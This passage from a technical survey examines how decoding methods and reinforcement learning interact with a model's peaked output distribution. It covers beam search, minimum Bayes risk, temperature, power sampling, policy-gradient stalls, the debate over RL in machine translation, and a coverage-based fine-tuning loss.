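These translation models spread probability far more widely than the four-output example, in which one output has a probability of 0.90. For 47% of the English news sentences, all 1,000 German translations were different. This overstates their variety, since two strings that differ only by a full stop count as different. Still, much of the similarity among beam outputs comes from the search, so a trainer who looked only at those outputs would underestimate the variety the model can produce.

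A single random sample is usually worse than the beam search output, but the best of a few dozen samples is better. The scores below are METEOR scores, averaged over both translation directions on the test sets of Eikema and Aziz. METEOR is similar to BLEU but also works on single sentences.

| Languages | Beam search | One sample | Best of 30 samples, chosen with the human translation | Minimum Bayes risk, 30 samples |
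|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | 37.1 | 23.6 | 38.3 | 34.4 |
| English with Nepali or Sinhala | 24.3 | 21.8 | 28.9 | 26.0 |

Choosing the best sample for the best-of-30 column requires a human translation to score against, which a trainer has for every training sentence. The best sample outscored the beam search output after 15 to 25 samples on English and German news, and after 5 to 10 for the other languages.

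### Choosing by agreement

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, the last column of the table, is for cases where no human translation is available. It uses the model's own samples as substitutes. Given S sampled translations $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ and a metric $u(y,h)$ that scores a candidate $h$ against a reference $y$, it returns

$$\arg\max_{h}\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u\big(y^{(s)}, h\big)$$

where $h$ ranges over the same samples. The winner is the translation that agrees best, on average, with all the others. An empty translation in the set does no harm, because it resembles none of them and scores badly.

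The method requires S generations and S² comparisons, or 900 comparisons for 30 samples. Eikema and Aziz found that it scored 1.7 METEOR points higher than beam search where training data was scarce, but 2.7 points lower on English and German. The metric $u$ must compare two texts, so it can't be a unit test or a star rating, which scores one output at a time.

### Sampling at a higher temperature

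If rare outputs are the valuable ones, sampling should produce more of them. Raising the temperature does this without increasing the computation per sample. In the four-output example, applying temperature 2 to whole outputs means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one.

| Output | Reward | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
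| A | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.0099 | 0.073 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0074 |

D becomes 74 times as probable, so an even chance of finding it takes 94 samples instead of about 6,900. The average reward falls only slightly, from 0.506 to 0.504, even though C, the worst output, appears seven times as often.

Real systems can't rescale the probabilities of whole outputs exactly, because that would require the probability of every possible output. They apply the temperature to each token's distribution instead, and the result depends on where the outputs diverge. If A differs from B, C and D at the first token, and those three differ from one another at the second, D's probability is 0.0061 instead of 0.0074.

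That difference is small. A much bigger difference is that the example has only four outputs, whereas a real model can also write an enormous number of nonsensical ones. Suppose that at each step one sensible token has a probability of 0.99 and 100 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At temperature 2, the combined probability of the unsuitable tokens rises to about one half, and the chance of writing 20 tokens with no unsuitable ones falls from 82% to about one in a million. Nucleus sampling would exclude most of the unsuitable tokens, but it might also exclude useful rare ones.

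There is usually a workable range of temperatures in between. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2021) reports nonsense at temperatures of 1 and above, almost no variety at 0.5 and below, and the best results for sampling and reranking at 0.75. *Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (2026) describes the same trade-off in models that don't write from left to right, and finds that the best temperature differs between data sets. The next section covers the further effects of the temperature used during reinforcement learning.

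### Search guided by a predicted score

All the methods so far apply the reward only to finished outputs, because a black-box reward can't score half a sentence. Leblond and colleagues trained a value network that takes the source sentence and an unfinished translation and predicts the score the finished translation will receive. To train it, they translated the whole training set with a translation model, scored the results, and used those scores as targets.

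The network guided two search methods. Value-guided beam search uses both the predicted score and the log-probability to choose which partial outputs to keep. Monte Carlo tree search explores a tree of possible continuations before it commits to each token, and it spends most of its effort on branches that have a high predicted score or that it has rarely visited. These methods and plain sampling each had a budget of 50 network evaluations per token, compared with 4 for ordinary beam search.

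The researchers tried to raise BLEU and Multilingual BERTScore, which compares a translation with its source sentence rather than with a human translation. Random text scores about 68 on Multilingual BERTScore, and human translations score 81 to 83.

| Method | BLEU, English to German | Multilingual BERTScore, English to German | Multilingual BERTScore, English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 27.75 | 83.40 | 84.48 |
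| Value-guided beam search | 27.17 | 85.10 | 85.80 |
| Tree search with the value network | 27.47 | 84.97 | 86.31 |
| Sampling, keeping the best-scoring output | not possible | 85.11 | 86.12 |
| Tree search that completes each branch and scores it | not possible | 85.76 | 86.87 |

The value network didn't help with BLEU because BLEU is hard to predict without the human translation. In a further experiment, a network given the human translation predicted the BLEU score of a finished output with an average error of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only the source sentence, the error was 0.111. Predicting BLEU without the human translation requires predicting what the human wrote, which is the translation problem itself.

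Sampling and reranking did surprisingly well for a simple method. With 300 evaluations per token, it scored 85.89 for German and 86.90 for French, ahead of value-guided beam search and of tree search with the value network. A trainer who can query the reward with little compute therefore has little reason to build a value network first. However, multilingual BERTScore gave machine translations higher scores than human ones, so some of these gains may come from errors in the score, which a later section discusses.

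### When likely outputs are better: reasoning

Work on mathematics and programming seems to show the opposite. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) obtained large gains without any reward or training by making likely outputs even likelier. Its method raises the probability of each whole output to the fourth power and rescales to get what is called the power distribution, which amounts to using a whole-output temperature of 1/4.

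*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains how raising a model's output probabilities to a power can help. A model may give the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer and still be wrong most of the time, because there are so many wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 and 80 wrong ones have 0.01 each. Ordinary sampling is then wrong 80% of the time. Raising each probability to the fourth power and renormalizing gives the correct answer more than 99.9% of the probability.

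Using a low temperature on each token doesn't have the same effect, as Karan and Du show with a two-token example. In a variant of their example, the output *ab* has a probability of 0.44, and *ba* and *bb* have 0.28 each. The first token is therefore *b* with a probability of 0.56, and a low temperature raises this further, although *b* leads only to the two less probable outputs. Squaring the probabilities of whole outputs and renormalizing gives *a* a 55% chance of being the first token, because the power distribution accounts for what can follow a token.

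Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, so Karan and Du approximate it step by step. The program picks a random position in the text written so far, has the model rewrite everything from there, and compares the new version with the old one. It always accepts a new version that is sufficiently more probable and sometimes accepts a less probable one, according to a standard formula. It repeats this ten times for every 192 tokens of text, which uses about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

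Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH competition problems from 49.6% to 74.8%. A low token temperature alone reached 69.0%, and training with GRPO reached 78.5%. On programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the GRPO model, which had been trained on mathematics.

Later work has made these gains look less remarkable. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) tested the base model Qwen2.5-7B on the same 500 problems. Ordinary sampling solved 39.0%, and low-temperature sampling solved 63.1%. Drawing several low-temperature samples and keeping the one with the highest average token log-probability solved 67.2%. The power sampler tested, which *Power-SMC* (2026) reports to be 7 to 40 times faster than the original, solved 70.6%. The paper concludes that most of the benefit comes from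 picking likely outputs, whatever the method. The results in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) partly contradict this, because keeping the most likely of N samples did clearly worse than power sampling with repeated rewriting.

Results on harder problems are less encouraging. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found gains of 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH with three base models, but no consistent gain on the AIME, where the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% and more responses ended in repetition.

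The model's own confidence is also a poor guide in a beam search over whole reasoning steps. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tried beams of up to four with three models of seven or eight billion parameters. When steps were ranked by the model's own confidence, a beam of four left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by 3.9 and 5.4 points. When steps were ranked by a separate network trained to judge reasoning steps, the accuracy of all three models rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

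The translation and reasoning results show the same pattern. A moderate preference for likely outputs raises the average reward, but too strong a preference produces poor outputs. Beam search beats a single sample in translation, and a low temperature beats ordinary sampling in mathematics. However, exact search produced empty translations, and when Talwar and colleagues trained the base model to match the power distribution much more closely than the samplers do, it collapsed into overly short answers.

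When the goal is to find new outputs, the range of a model's samples matters more than their average quality. The evidence on how power sampling affects that range is mixed. Karan and Du found that power sampling solved as many problems as the base model when both had many attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that, with eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of 500 problems at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408. Ten problems were solved only by ordinary sampling and two only by power sampling. Talwar and colleagues report that a mild exponent of 1.5 raised pass@k at large k, while higher exponents lowered it.

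The effect of sharpening the distribution depends largely on whether the most probable output is a good one. In the four-output example, the most probable output, A, is not. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing gives A 99.99% of the probability, lowers the expected reward from 0.506 to 0.500, and reduces D's probability to about one in six quadrillion.

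## Why reinforcement learning stalls on a peaked model

Unlike best-of-N, which leaves the model unchanged, reinforcement learning trains the model to write good outputs more often. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) presented an early recipe for text in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They first trained a recurrent network by maximum likelihood. They then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence, which the model sampled itself, and kept the likelihood loss on the earlier words. After some further training, they extended REINFORCE to another two or three words, and they repeated this until it covered the whole sentence. They named the method MIXER, for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce.

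MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-to-English translation. On headline writing, it raised ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output, from 13.01 to 16.22. Plain REINFORCE, starting from a random network, never converged in a reasonable time. Ranzato and colleagues attribute this to the random network's high perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. An untrained network's perplexity is close to its vocabulary size, about 10,000 words in their case, while a well-trained network's is about 50.

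Likelihood training therefore makes the search feasible by ruling out almost every option, but the excluded options may include high-reward outputs, and REINFORCE will then rarely sample them. A second obstacle remains even if the trainer can compute the expected reward exactly, without sampling.

### The update on a softmax

Suppose each output $a$ has its own score $\theta_a$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_a$. Raising $\theta_a$ raises $p_a$ at the rate $p_a(1-p_a)$ and lowers every other $p_b$ at the rate $p_a p_b$. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives the gradient of the expected reward:

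$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = p_a r_a - p_a\sum_b p_b r_b = p_a\,(r_a - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_b p_b r_b$$

An output's score rises if its reward is above the average, but at a rate proportional to its current probability. The numbers below are for the four outputs of the earlier example, where $\bar r = 0.506$.

| Output | Probability | Reward minus average | Rate of change of the score |
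|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.006 | −0.0055 |
| B | 0.09 | +0.094 | +0.0085 |
| C | 0.0099 | −0.306 | −0.0030 |
| D | 0.0001 | +0.494 | +0.00005 |

D's reward exceeds the average by five times as much as B's does, but D is 900 times less probable, so B's score rises about 170 times faster.

D can even lose probability. It gains a little at first because A's probability is falling. But once A and B reach 0.50 and 0.49, with C and D at their starting probabilities, B's score rises fast enough to reduce D's probability as well. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this a "gravity well" and shows that when the best action's probability is close to zero, a worse action can easily gain more from an update, and the best action's probability may fall.

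The length of the detour depends heavily on the starting point. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, ran exact gradient ascent on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy came close to the optimum in about 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

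They also prove that exact gradient ascent eventually reaches the best action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ updates is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training. If $c$ is 0.0001, the bound takes a billion updates to fall to 0.1. Training may be much faster than the bound implies, but the guarantee is of little use for an output like D.

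The delay can be worse when the model makes several decisions in a row. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of states in which the best action's score keeps falling until the policy improves at an earlier state.

In practice the trainer also has to wait for the model to sample D, and one sample raises D's probability only slightly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the average reward as the baseline, it rises from 0.0001 to about 0.00011.

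### Why a constant reward makes a distribution more peaked

Suppose every output earns a reward of 1 and the trainer subtracts no baseline. Every reward equals the average, so the expected update is zero, but individual updates are not. If the model samples output $y$, the update raises the score of $y$ by $\eta(1-p_y)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and lowers the score of every other output $a$ by $\eta p_a$.

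With $\eta = 0.1$, sampling A in the four-output example raises A's probability from 0.900 to 0.902, and sampling B lowers it to 0.883. The increases happen nine times out of ten, so they roughly cancel the larger decreases on average. But the same source sentence and partial translation seldom occur together more than a few times in training, so for most of these contexts only the increases occur.

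The updates also shrink as the distribution becomes more peaked. The average squared change in the scores is proportional to $1 - \sum_a p_a^2$, which is zero when one output has all the probability. A distribution that has drifted into a peaked state therefore leaves it slowly.

Without a baseline, rewards such as BLEU have the same effect, on top of whatever the model learns from them about quality. They are never negative, so they raise the probability of every sampled output, even a bad one.

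### What a baseline changes

Subtracting a baseline is usually meant to reduce noise, but *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the choice of baseline also affects whether a policy settles too early. The paper compares two baselines that give the same variance, set half a unit above and half a unit below the lowest-variance baseline. There were three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best action started with a probability of about 0.6%. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best action, while some runs with the lower one got stuck on the second-best action.

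The baseline affects exploration because it changes the sign of the update. With a low baseline, nearly every sampled action earns a reward above the baseline, so the update makes the policy more likely to repeat that action. With a high baseline, mediocre actions fall below it, and the update shifts probability from them to actions the policy hasn't tried. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour committal and the second non-committal.

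The proofs that a policy can lock onto a bad action forever apply to the natural policy gradient, which divides the update by the sampled action's probability and so takes larger steps than REINFORCE, the ordinary policy gradient. Experiments with REINFORCE in the same paper gave similar results. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also studies the natural policy gradient, and proves that it converges to the best policy when the policy's average reward is subtracted from each reward. The paper suggests that reducing committal behaviour may matter more than reducing variance.

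A baseline doesn't always help in translation. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) trained a separate small network to predict the reward and used its prediction as the baseline. This changed BLEU by no more than 0.04 on three translation tasks. They suspect that the model's probability was so concentrated that one sampled translation already represented the distribution well.

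Their other results fit this explanation. REINFORCE with sampled translations improved on likelihood training by only 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU. With translations from beam search, the gain was always below 0.2. They attribute this smaller gain to the similarity of beam outputs.

### The case against reinforcement learning in translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) asked whether such gains came from the reward at all. They called the sharpening described above the peakiness effect and tested how much it mattered in simulations and in a real translation system.

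The simulations modelled the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715. The starting scores came from a trained translation model, so the distributions were as peaked as real ones. The target token had a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most probable at the start had a reward of 1, and all others had 0. REINFORCE then updated the scores for 50,000 to a million steps.

The target became the most probable token within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. Choshen and colleagues estimate that a real training run makes about that many relevant updates. The average entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 as the model came to put almost all its probability on one token, which usually wasn't the best one.

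In a separate test with a constant reward, they made one update to each of 10,000 distributions. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85, and the probability of the most probable token rose far more often than it fell.

The simulations made learning easier for REINFORCE by using a noiseless reward and a learning rate about a thousand times higher than is usual in translation. But they left out parameter sharing between contexts, which helps a real network because it may learn to use a word in one sentence from that word's success in another.

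The translation experiment included that sharing. Choshen and colleagues trained a German-to-English model by maximum likelihood, then trained it further with REINFORCE on sentences from the same training set. When the trained model's first choice was wrong, it ranked the word piece in the human translation fourth or lower about half the time. If the simulations were a good guide, REINFORCE could not correct those errors.

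| German to English | BLEU |
|---|---|
| After likelihood training | 30.31 |
| After REINFORCE with a BLEU-based reward | 30.73 |
| After REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1 | 30.72 |

The reward made almost no difference. After training with the real reward, the model ranked more of the human translation's tokens first and fewer second, while the other top-ten ranks showed little consistent change. Its distribution also became sharper, with average entropy falling from 3.45 to 2.82. Learning stopped when the researchers subtracted a baseline that made the average reward zero, although this sped up learning in their simulations. They concluded that the gain might come partly from the sharper distribution.

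This is good evidence that the 0.4-point gain in this system did not depend on the reward. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the model had already learned from the same sentences and had little left to gain.

### Minimum risk training

The same paper criticised minimum risk training, which was then a popular alternative to REINFORCE. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, had adapted it from older translation systems. It samples a set $S$ of translations, removes duplicates, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one within the set:

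$$Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \tilde R = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,R(x,y)$$

Training raises $\tilde R$, the average reward under $Q$. Differentiating gives the update direction

$$\nabla_\theta \tilde R = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(R(x,y) - \tilde R\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The method has a built-in baseline because the update compares each translation with the average of its own set. In a softmax with one score per output, the scores of unsampled outputs don't change.

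The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the model's probabilities affect the weights. Shen and colleagues used 0.005, which nearly removes their effect. If A and D from the four-output example appear in the same set, A's weight is only about 5% larger than D's, although A is 9,000 times more probable. But D still has to be sampled into the set, and a peaked model mostly samples duplicates.

When each set was built from 100 samples plus the human translation (a practice discussed in a later section), BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese-to-English test sets. It rose by about 1.4 points for English to French and 1.6 for English to German. Two people compared 100 Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which system produced them, and preferred the new ones about 54% of the time and the old ones about 23%. A constant reward would have had no effect, because every translation's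 reward would equal the average for its set.

Choshen and colleagues proved that the method does not maximise expected reward. Their counterexample has three outputs and a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\theta - \theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. With sets of two samples and $\alpha = 1$, the average update of minimum risk training raises $\theta$ when it is below about 0.295 and lowers it when it is above, so training settles near 0.295 instead. The rescaling causes this because it makes an output's weight depend on which other output the model drew with it, and averaging over all possible pairs doesn't recover the policy gradient.

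The proof is correct, but the loss in this example is tiny. The expected reward is 0.5625 at the true maximum and about 0.5605 where minimum risk training stops. The argument does not show that the loss is large in real systems.

The more practical criticism came from repeating the vocabulary simulation with minimum risk training, using 20 samples per step. The distribution sharpened much less than under REINFORCE, but the target still struggled to reach the top if it started any lower than second. When it started second, it did reach the top.

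### The reply: a model with something left to learn

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the earlier experiment had tested the method where it could help least. They used BLEU as the reward to train two German-to-English models on TED talks. One had already been trained on the same talks, and the other on data from WMT15, a translation competition that tests on news, so the talks were a new domain for it. The table shows BLEU on unseen talks, with a beam size of five.

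| Second stage of training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 |
| Policy gradient, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 |
| Policy gradient with average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| The same with temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 |
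| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

In the same domain, no method gained more than 0.6 points, much as Choshen and colleagues had found. In the new domain, the best policy gradient gained 4.5 points and minimum risk training gained 6.7. Supervised training on the human translations of the talks reached 29.38. The policy gradient achieved half of supervised training's gain and minimum risk training three quarters, without training directly on those translations. The comparison between the two methods is uneven because minimum risk training learned from five translations per sentence and the policy gradient from one.

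The constant reward gave no meaningful gain in either domain. In the new domain, it hurt performance at the standard learning rate and added only 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate. This contradicts the earlier finding that a constant reward worked as well as a real one. The two groups used different models, data and reward calculations, and neither paper identifies which difference caused the conflicting results.

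The new-domain results also show that a model can become more peaked without improving. Based on the changes Kiegeland and Kreutzer report, training with a constant reward raised the average probability of the model's first-choice token from about 0.45 to 0.97, and minimum risk training raised it nearly as much. But the average probability of the tokens in the human translations fell by 0.12 under the constant reward and rose by 0.13 under minimum risk training, which used an informative reward.

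In the new domain, the baseline added 1.9 points to the plain policy gradient, and rescaling the rewards in each batch to run from −0.5 to 0.5 added 0.9. Both changes let the update push the model away from bad translations. The baseline added less than 0.2 points in the original training domain, which may help to explain why Wu and colleagues saw no benefit from theirs.

### Temperature and low-ranked tokens

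Choshen and colleagues had doubted that training could lift low-ranked tokens to higher ranks. Kiegeland and Kreutzer checked this on the same-domain model by recording the rank of every token of the human translations before and after training. Training did move some of these tokens out of the lowest ranks, and it moved more with a higher sampling temperature or with the baseline.

In the new domain, however, raising the temperature lowered BLEU, from 23.82 at 0.8 to 22.62 at 1.0 and 21.58 at 1.2. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that less exploration helps when the model is unfamiliar with the data. A likely cause is that higher temperatures produced more bad translations, and the update, which used one sample per sentence and no baseline, reinforced them too. With the baseline added, temperatures of 0.95 and 1.05 differed by only 0.3 BLEU points.

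A token can also rise many ranks without affecting what the model writes. Choshen and colleagues acknowledged that training might have lifted some tokens in their own system from very low ranks to ranks between 10 and 1,000, but they thought the probabilities at those ranks were too low to affect the output. Such a rise might still help later training, because the model would tend to sample the token sooner, but neither experiment ran long enough to test that.

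The number of tokens to choose from also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022) compared vocabularies of 17,000 to 31,000 word pieces with one of 1,000. Across four languages translated into English, minimum risk training gained an average of 0.3 BLEU with the large vocabularies and 1.2 with the small one. Training also lifted tokens from much lower ranks when the vocabulary was small. It reduced the share of correct tokens at 83 of the first hundred ranks, as those tokens moved up, compared with only 2 for the large vocabulary.

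That agrees with *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), which proves that on some problems softmax gradient ascent needs a number of updates at least proportional to the number of actions to leave a poor region. But the small-vocabulary models began so far behind that they still scored lower after reinforcement learning (for German, 23.23 against 25.67).

Yehudai and colleagues therefore tried to keep a large vocabulary and have what the model learns about one token carry over to related tokens. They set the token vectors in the network's last layer to those from BERT, a language model trained on much more text, and held them fixed. If two tokens have similar vectors, rewarding one also raises the probability of the other. The final models scored 1.5 BLEU higher on average than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of that improvement came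 from better likelihood training, but the gain from the reinforcement stage also grew, from 0.2 to about 0.65 BLEU.

### Which claims survive

Both sides of this dispute used translation models that are very small by current standards and drew between one and twenty samples at a time. Methods such as GRPO subtract the average reward of a group, so a constant reward now produces no update. The claim with the least support is that training works as well without an informative reward. It held for one system on familiar data and failed in both of Kiegeland and Kreutzer's settings.

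The peakiness effect itself is well supported, since every variant in the reply made the model more peaked. Bjare and Meredith found a similar effect outside translation in *Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks for Music Generation with Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They used REINFORCE to train a model of folk tunes, with a second network's estimate that a tune was real as the reward. At one point in a sample tune, training reduced the entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.3 to 0.9, amplifying a few of the continuations the model already favoured and dropping most of the rest. However, the average reward was only 0.016 out of 1, so the model was learning from almost no signal.

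The claim that reinforcement learning mainly reorders the model's top few choices is harder to settle. The softmax update and the simulations both support it. The reply shows that low-ranked tokens can change rank, but this evidence comes from the same domain, where BLEU hardly changed. The large gains came in the new domain, where training could have improved the choice among translations the model already gave a reasonable probability. A gain of 6.7 BLEU is valuable either way, but it doesn't show that training found translations the model would almost never have sampled before.

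### Signs of a stall

The average reward can rise either because a model is finding better outputs or because it is settling on the best of its usual ones. Comparing the average with the expected best of several samples helps tell these cases apart. In the four-output example, as training moves probability from A to B, the average reward rises from 0.506 towards 0.6, and the expected best of 16 samples rises from 0.579 towards 0.6. The gap between them closes because the model produces fewer alternatives to B. If D's probability fell to one in a million during this training, the expected best of 10,000 samples would drop from 0.853 to about 0.604. A trainer who repeated the best-of-N measurement during training would see this drop.

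Duplicate outputs give an earlier warning and require no extra sampling. A group of identical outputs is harmless when the reward is at its maximum, because the model has learned that prompt, but when the reward is mediocre, it means the model has stopped producing outputs it could learn from to do better.

Falling entropy alone does not show whether training is improving the model. Minimum risk training and the constant reward both made the new-domain model much more peaked, but they had opposite effects on the tokens of the human translations. Where reference outputs exist, the ranks of their tokens are more informative. If the only consistent change is that some of these tokens have moved from second place to first, training has done little more than reorder the model's top choices.

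A control run that gives each output a random reward can test whether the real reward is responsible for a gain. If the control improves the final score about as much as the real run, the gain doesn't come from the real reward. A constant reward doesn't work as a control with a group baseline, because it produces no update.

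## Supervised training that keeps more outputs within reach

Reinforcement learning makes little progress on outputs that the model almost never samples, and the supervised stage helps determine which outputs those are. Longer supervised training usually improves the model's first attempt, but it can also make correct answers so unlikely that repeated sampling misses them. A developer who tracks only first-attempt accuracy won't see this problem and has no reason to stop training.

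### Better first attempts, fewer problems solved

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems and tested it on 500 others. The model learned to write the final answer without any reasoning. The last column of the table gives results for about 4,000 samples per problem.

| Passes through the training data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
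|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With each training epoch, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. After four epochs, the model solved fewer problems with 4,000 samples than it had with 256 samples after one epoch. The same pattern appeared in the 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

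This can't happen on a single problem, because raising the probability $p$ of a correct answer raises $1-(1-p)^N$ for every $N$, but it can happen with two. Suppose one model is certain of the right answer to the first problem and certain of a wrong answer to the second. It solves half the problems however many samples it draws. Another model gives the right answer to each problem a probability of 0.1. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@N is $1-0.9^N$, which is 46.9% with six samples, overtakes the first model at 52.2% with seven, and reaches 99.5% with 50.

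Cross-entropy training moved Llama towards the first kind of model. The probability of its greedy answer to each test problem kept rising over the four epochs, but few of its most confident answers were correct. Drawing more samples from such a model mostly returns the same wrong answer.

How confident a model should be depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose it has narrowed a problem down to two answers, and the one it prefers is right 60% of the time. With one attempt, it should always give the preferred answer. With two independent attempts, it does best by giving that answer with probability 0.6 on each attempt, and with 16 attempts, about 0.51. Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove bounds with the same pattern for longer lists of answers, assuming that an answer the model ranks higher is at least as likely to be right.

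Easy problems did the most harm. MATH problems have difficulty grades from 1 (easiest) to 5, and the researchers calculated how a training step on new problems of each grade would affect pass@256. Every grade helped early in the first epoch, but near its end grade 2 no longer helped and grade 1 lowered pass@256.

### A loss that weakens once an answer is easy to sample

Their remedy, direct coverage optimisation, replaces the probability of the example with the probability of producing it at least once in $N$ samples. If the model gives the example a probability of $p$, the loss is

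$$\ell_N = -\log\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$$

Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-N(1-p)^{N-1}/\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$, while the derivative of the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, is $-1/p$. Dividing one by the other shows that the new update is the ordinary update multiplied by

$$F(N,p) = \frac{N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

The numerator is the chance that exactly one of $N$ samples matches the example, and the denominator is the chance that at least one does. $F$ is therefore close to 1 when a match is rare and close to 0 when several matches are likely.

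| Probability of the example | $F$ for N = 1 | $F$ for N = 16 | $F$ for N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0002 | almost 0 |

With $N = 1$, this is ordinary likelihood training. With a larger $N$, the update shrinks as the example's probability rises past roughly $1/N$. If the model in the four-output example had learned A with $N = 16$, training would have almost stopped raising A's probability well before it reached 0.90. However, the loss doesn't control which outputs keep the rest of the probability, so D would benefit only if the model already gave it some probability before fine-tuning.

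In the experiments on direct answers, the best value of $N$ in the loss was close to the number of attempts allowed at test time. Models trained with a large $N$ did badly when they had only a few attempts.

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that leads to it. The researchers estimated this sum by sampling, with $N = 64$.

| Epochs | Loss | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
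|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | Coverage | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | Coverage | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | Coverage | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

After five epochs, the coverage loss had raised pass@64 by 3.4 points and lowered pass@1 by 2.1 points. Ordinary training also reduced pass@64 much less here than with direct answers, by less than a point between the third and fifth epochs. The collapse in the earlier table therefore came partly from training the model to answer without reasoning.

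They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts or rejects each step. Applying the loss to whole proofs raised the success rate on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, from 37.4% to 38.7% with about 4,000 attempts per theorem. Applying it to each step, with a separate setting $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$, makes the model spread its probability over roughly $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ candidate steps, so a proof of $k$ steps has a probability of about $1/N_{\mathrm{eff}}^k$. If $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 8, a four-step proof has a probability of about one in 4,096, and 4,000 attempts have a fair chance of finding it. If $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 32, the probability falls to about one in a million.

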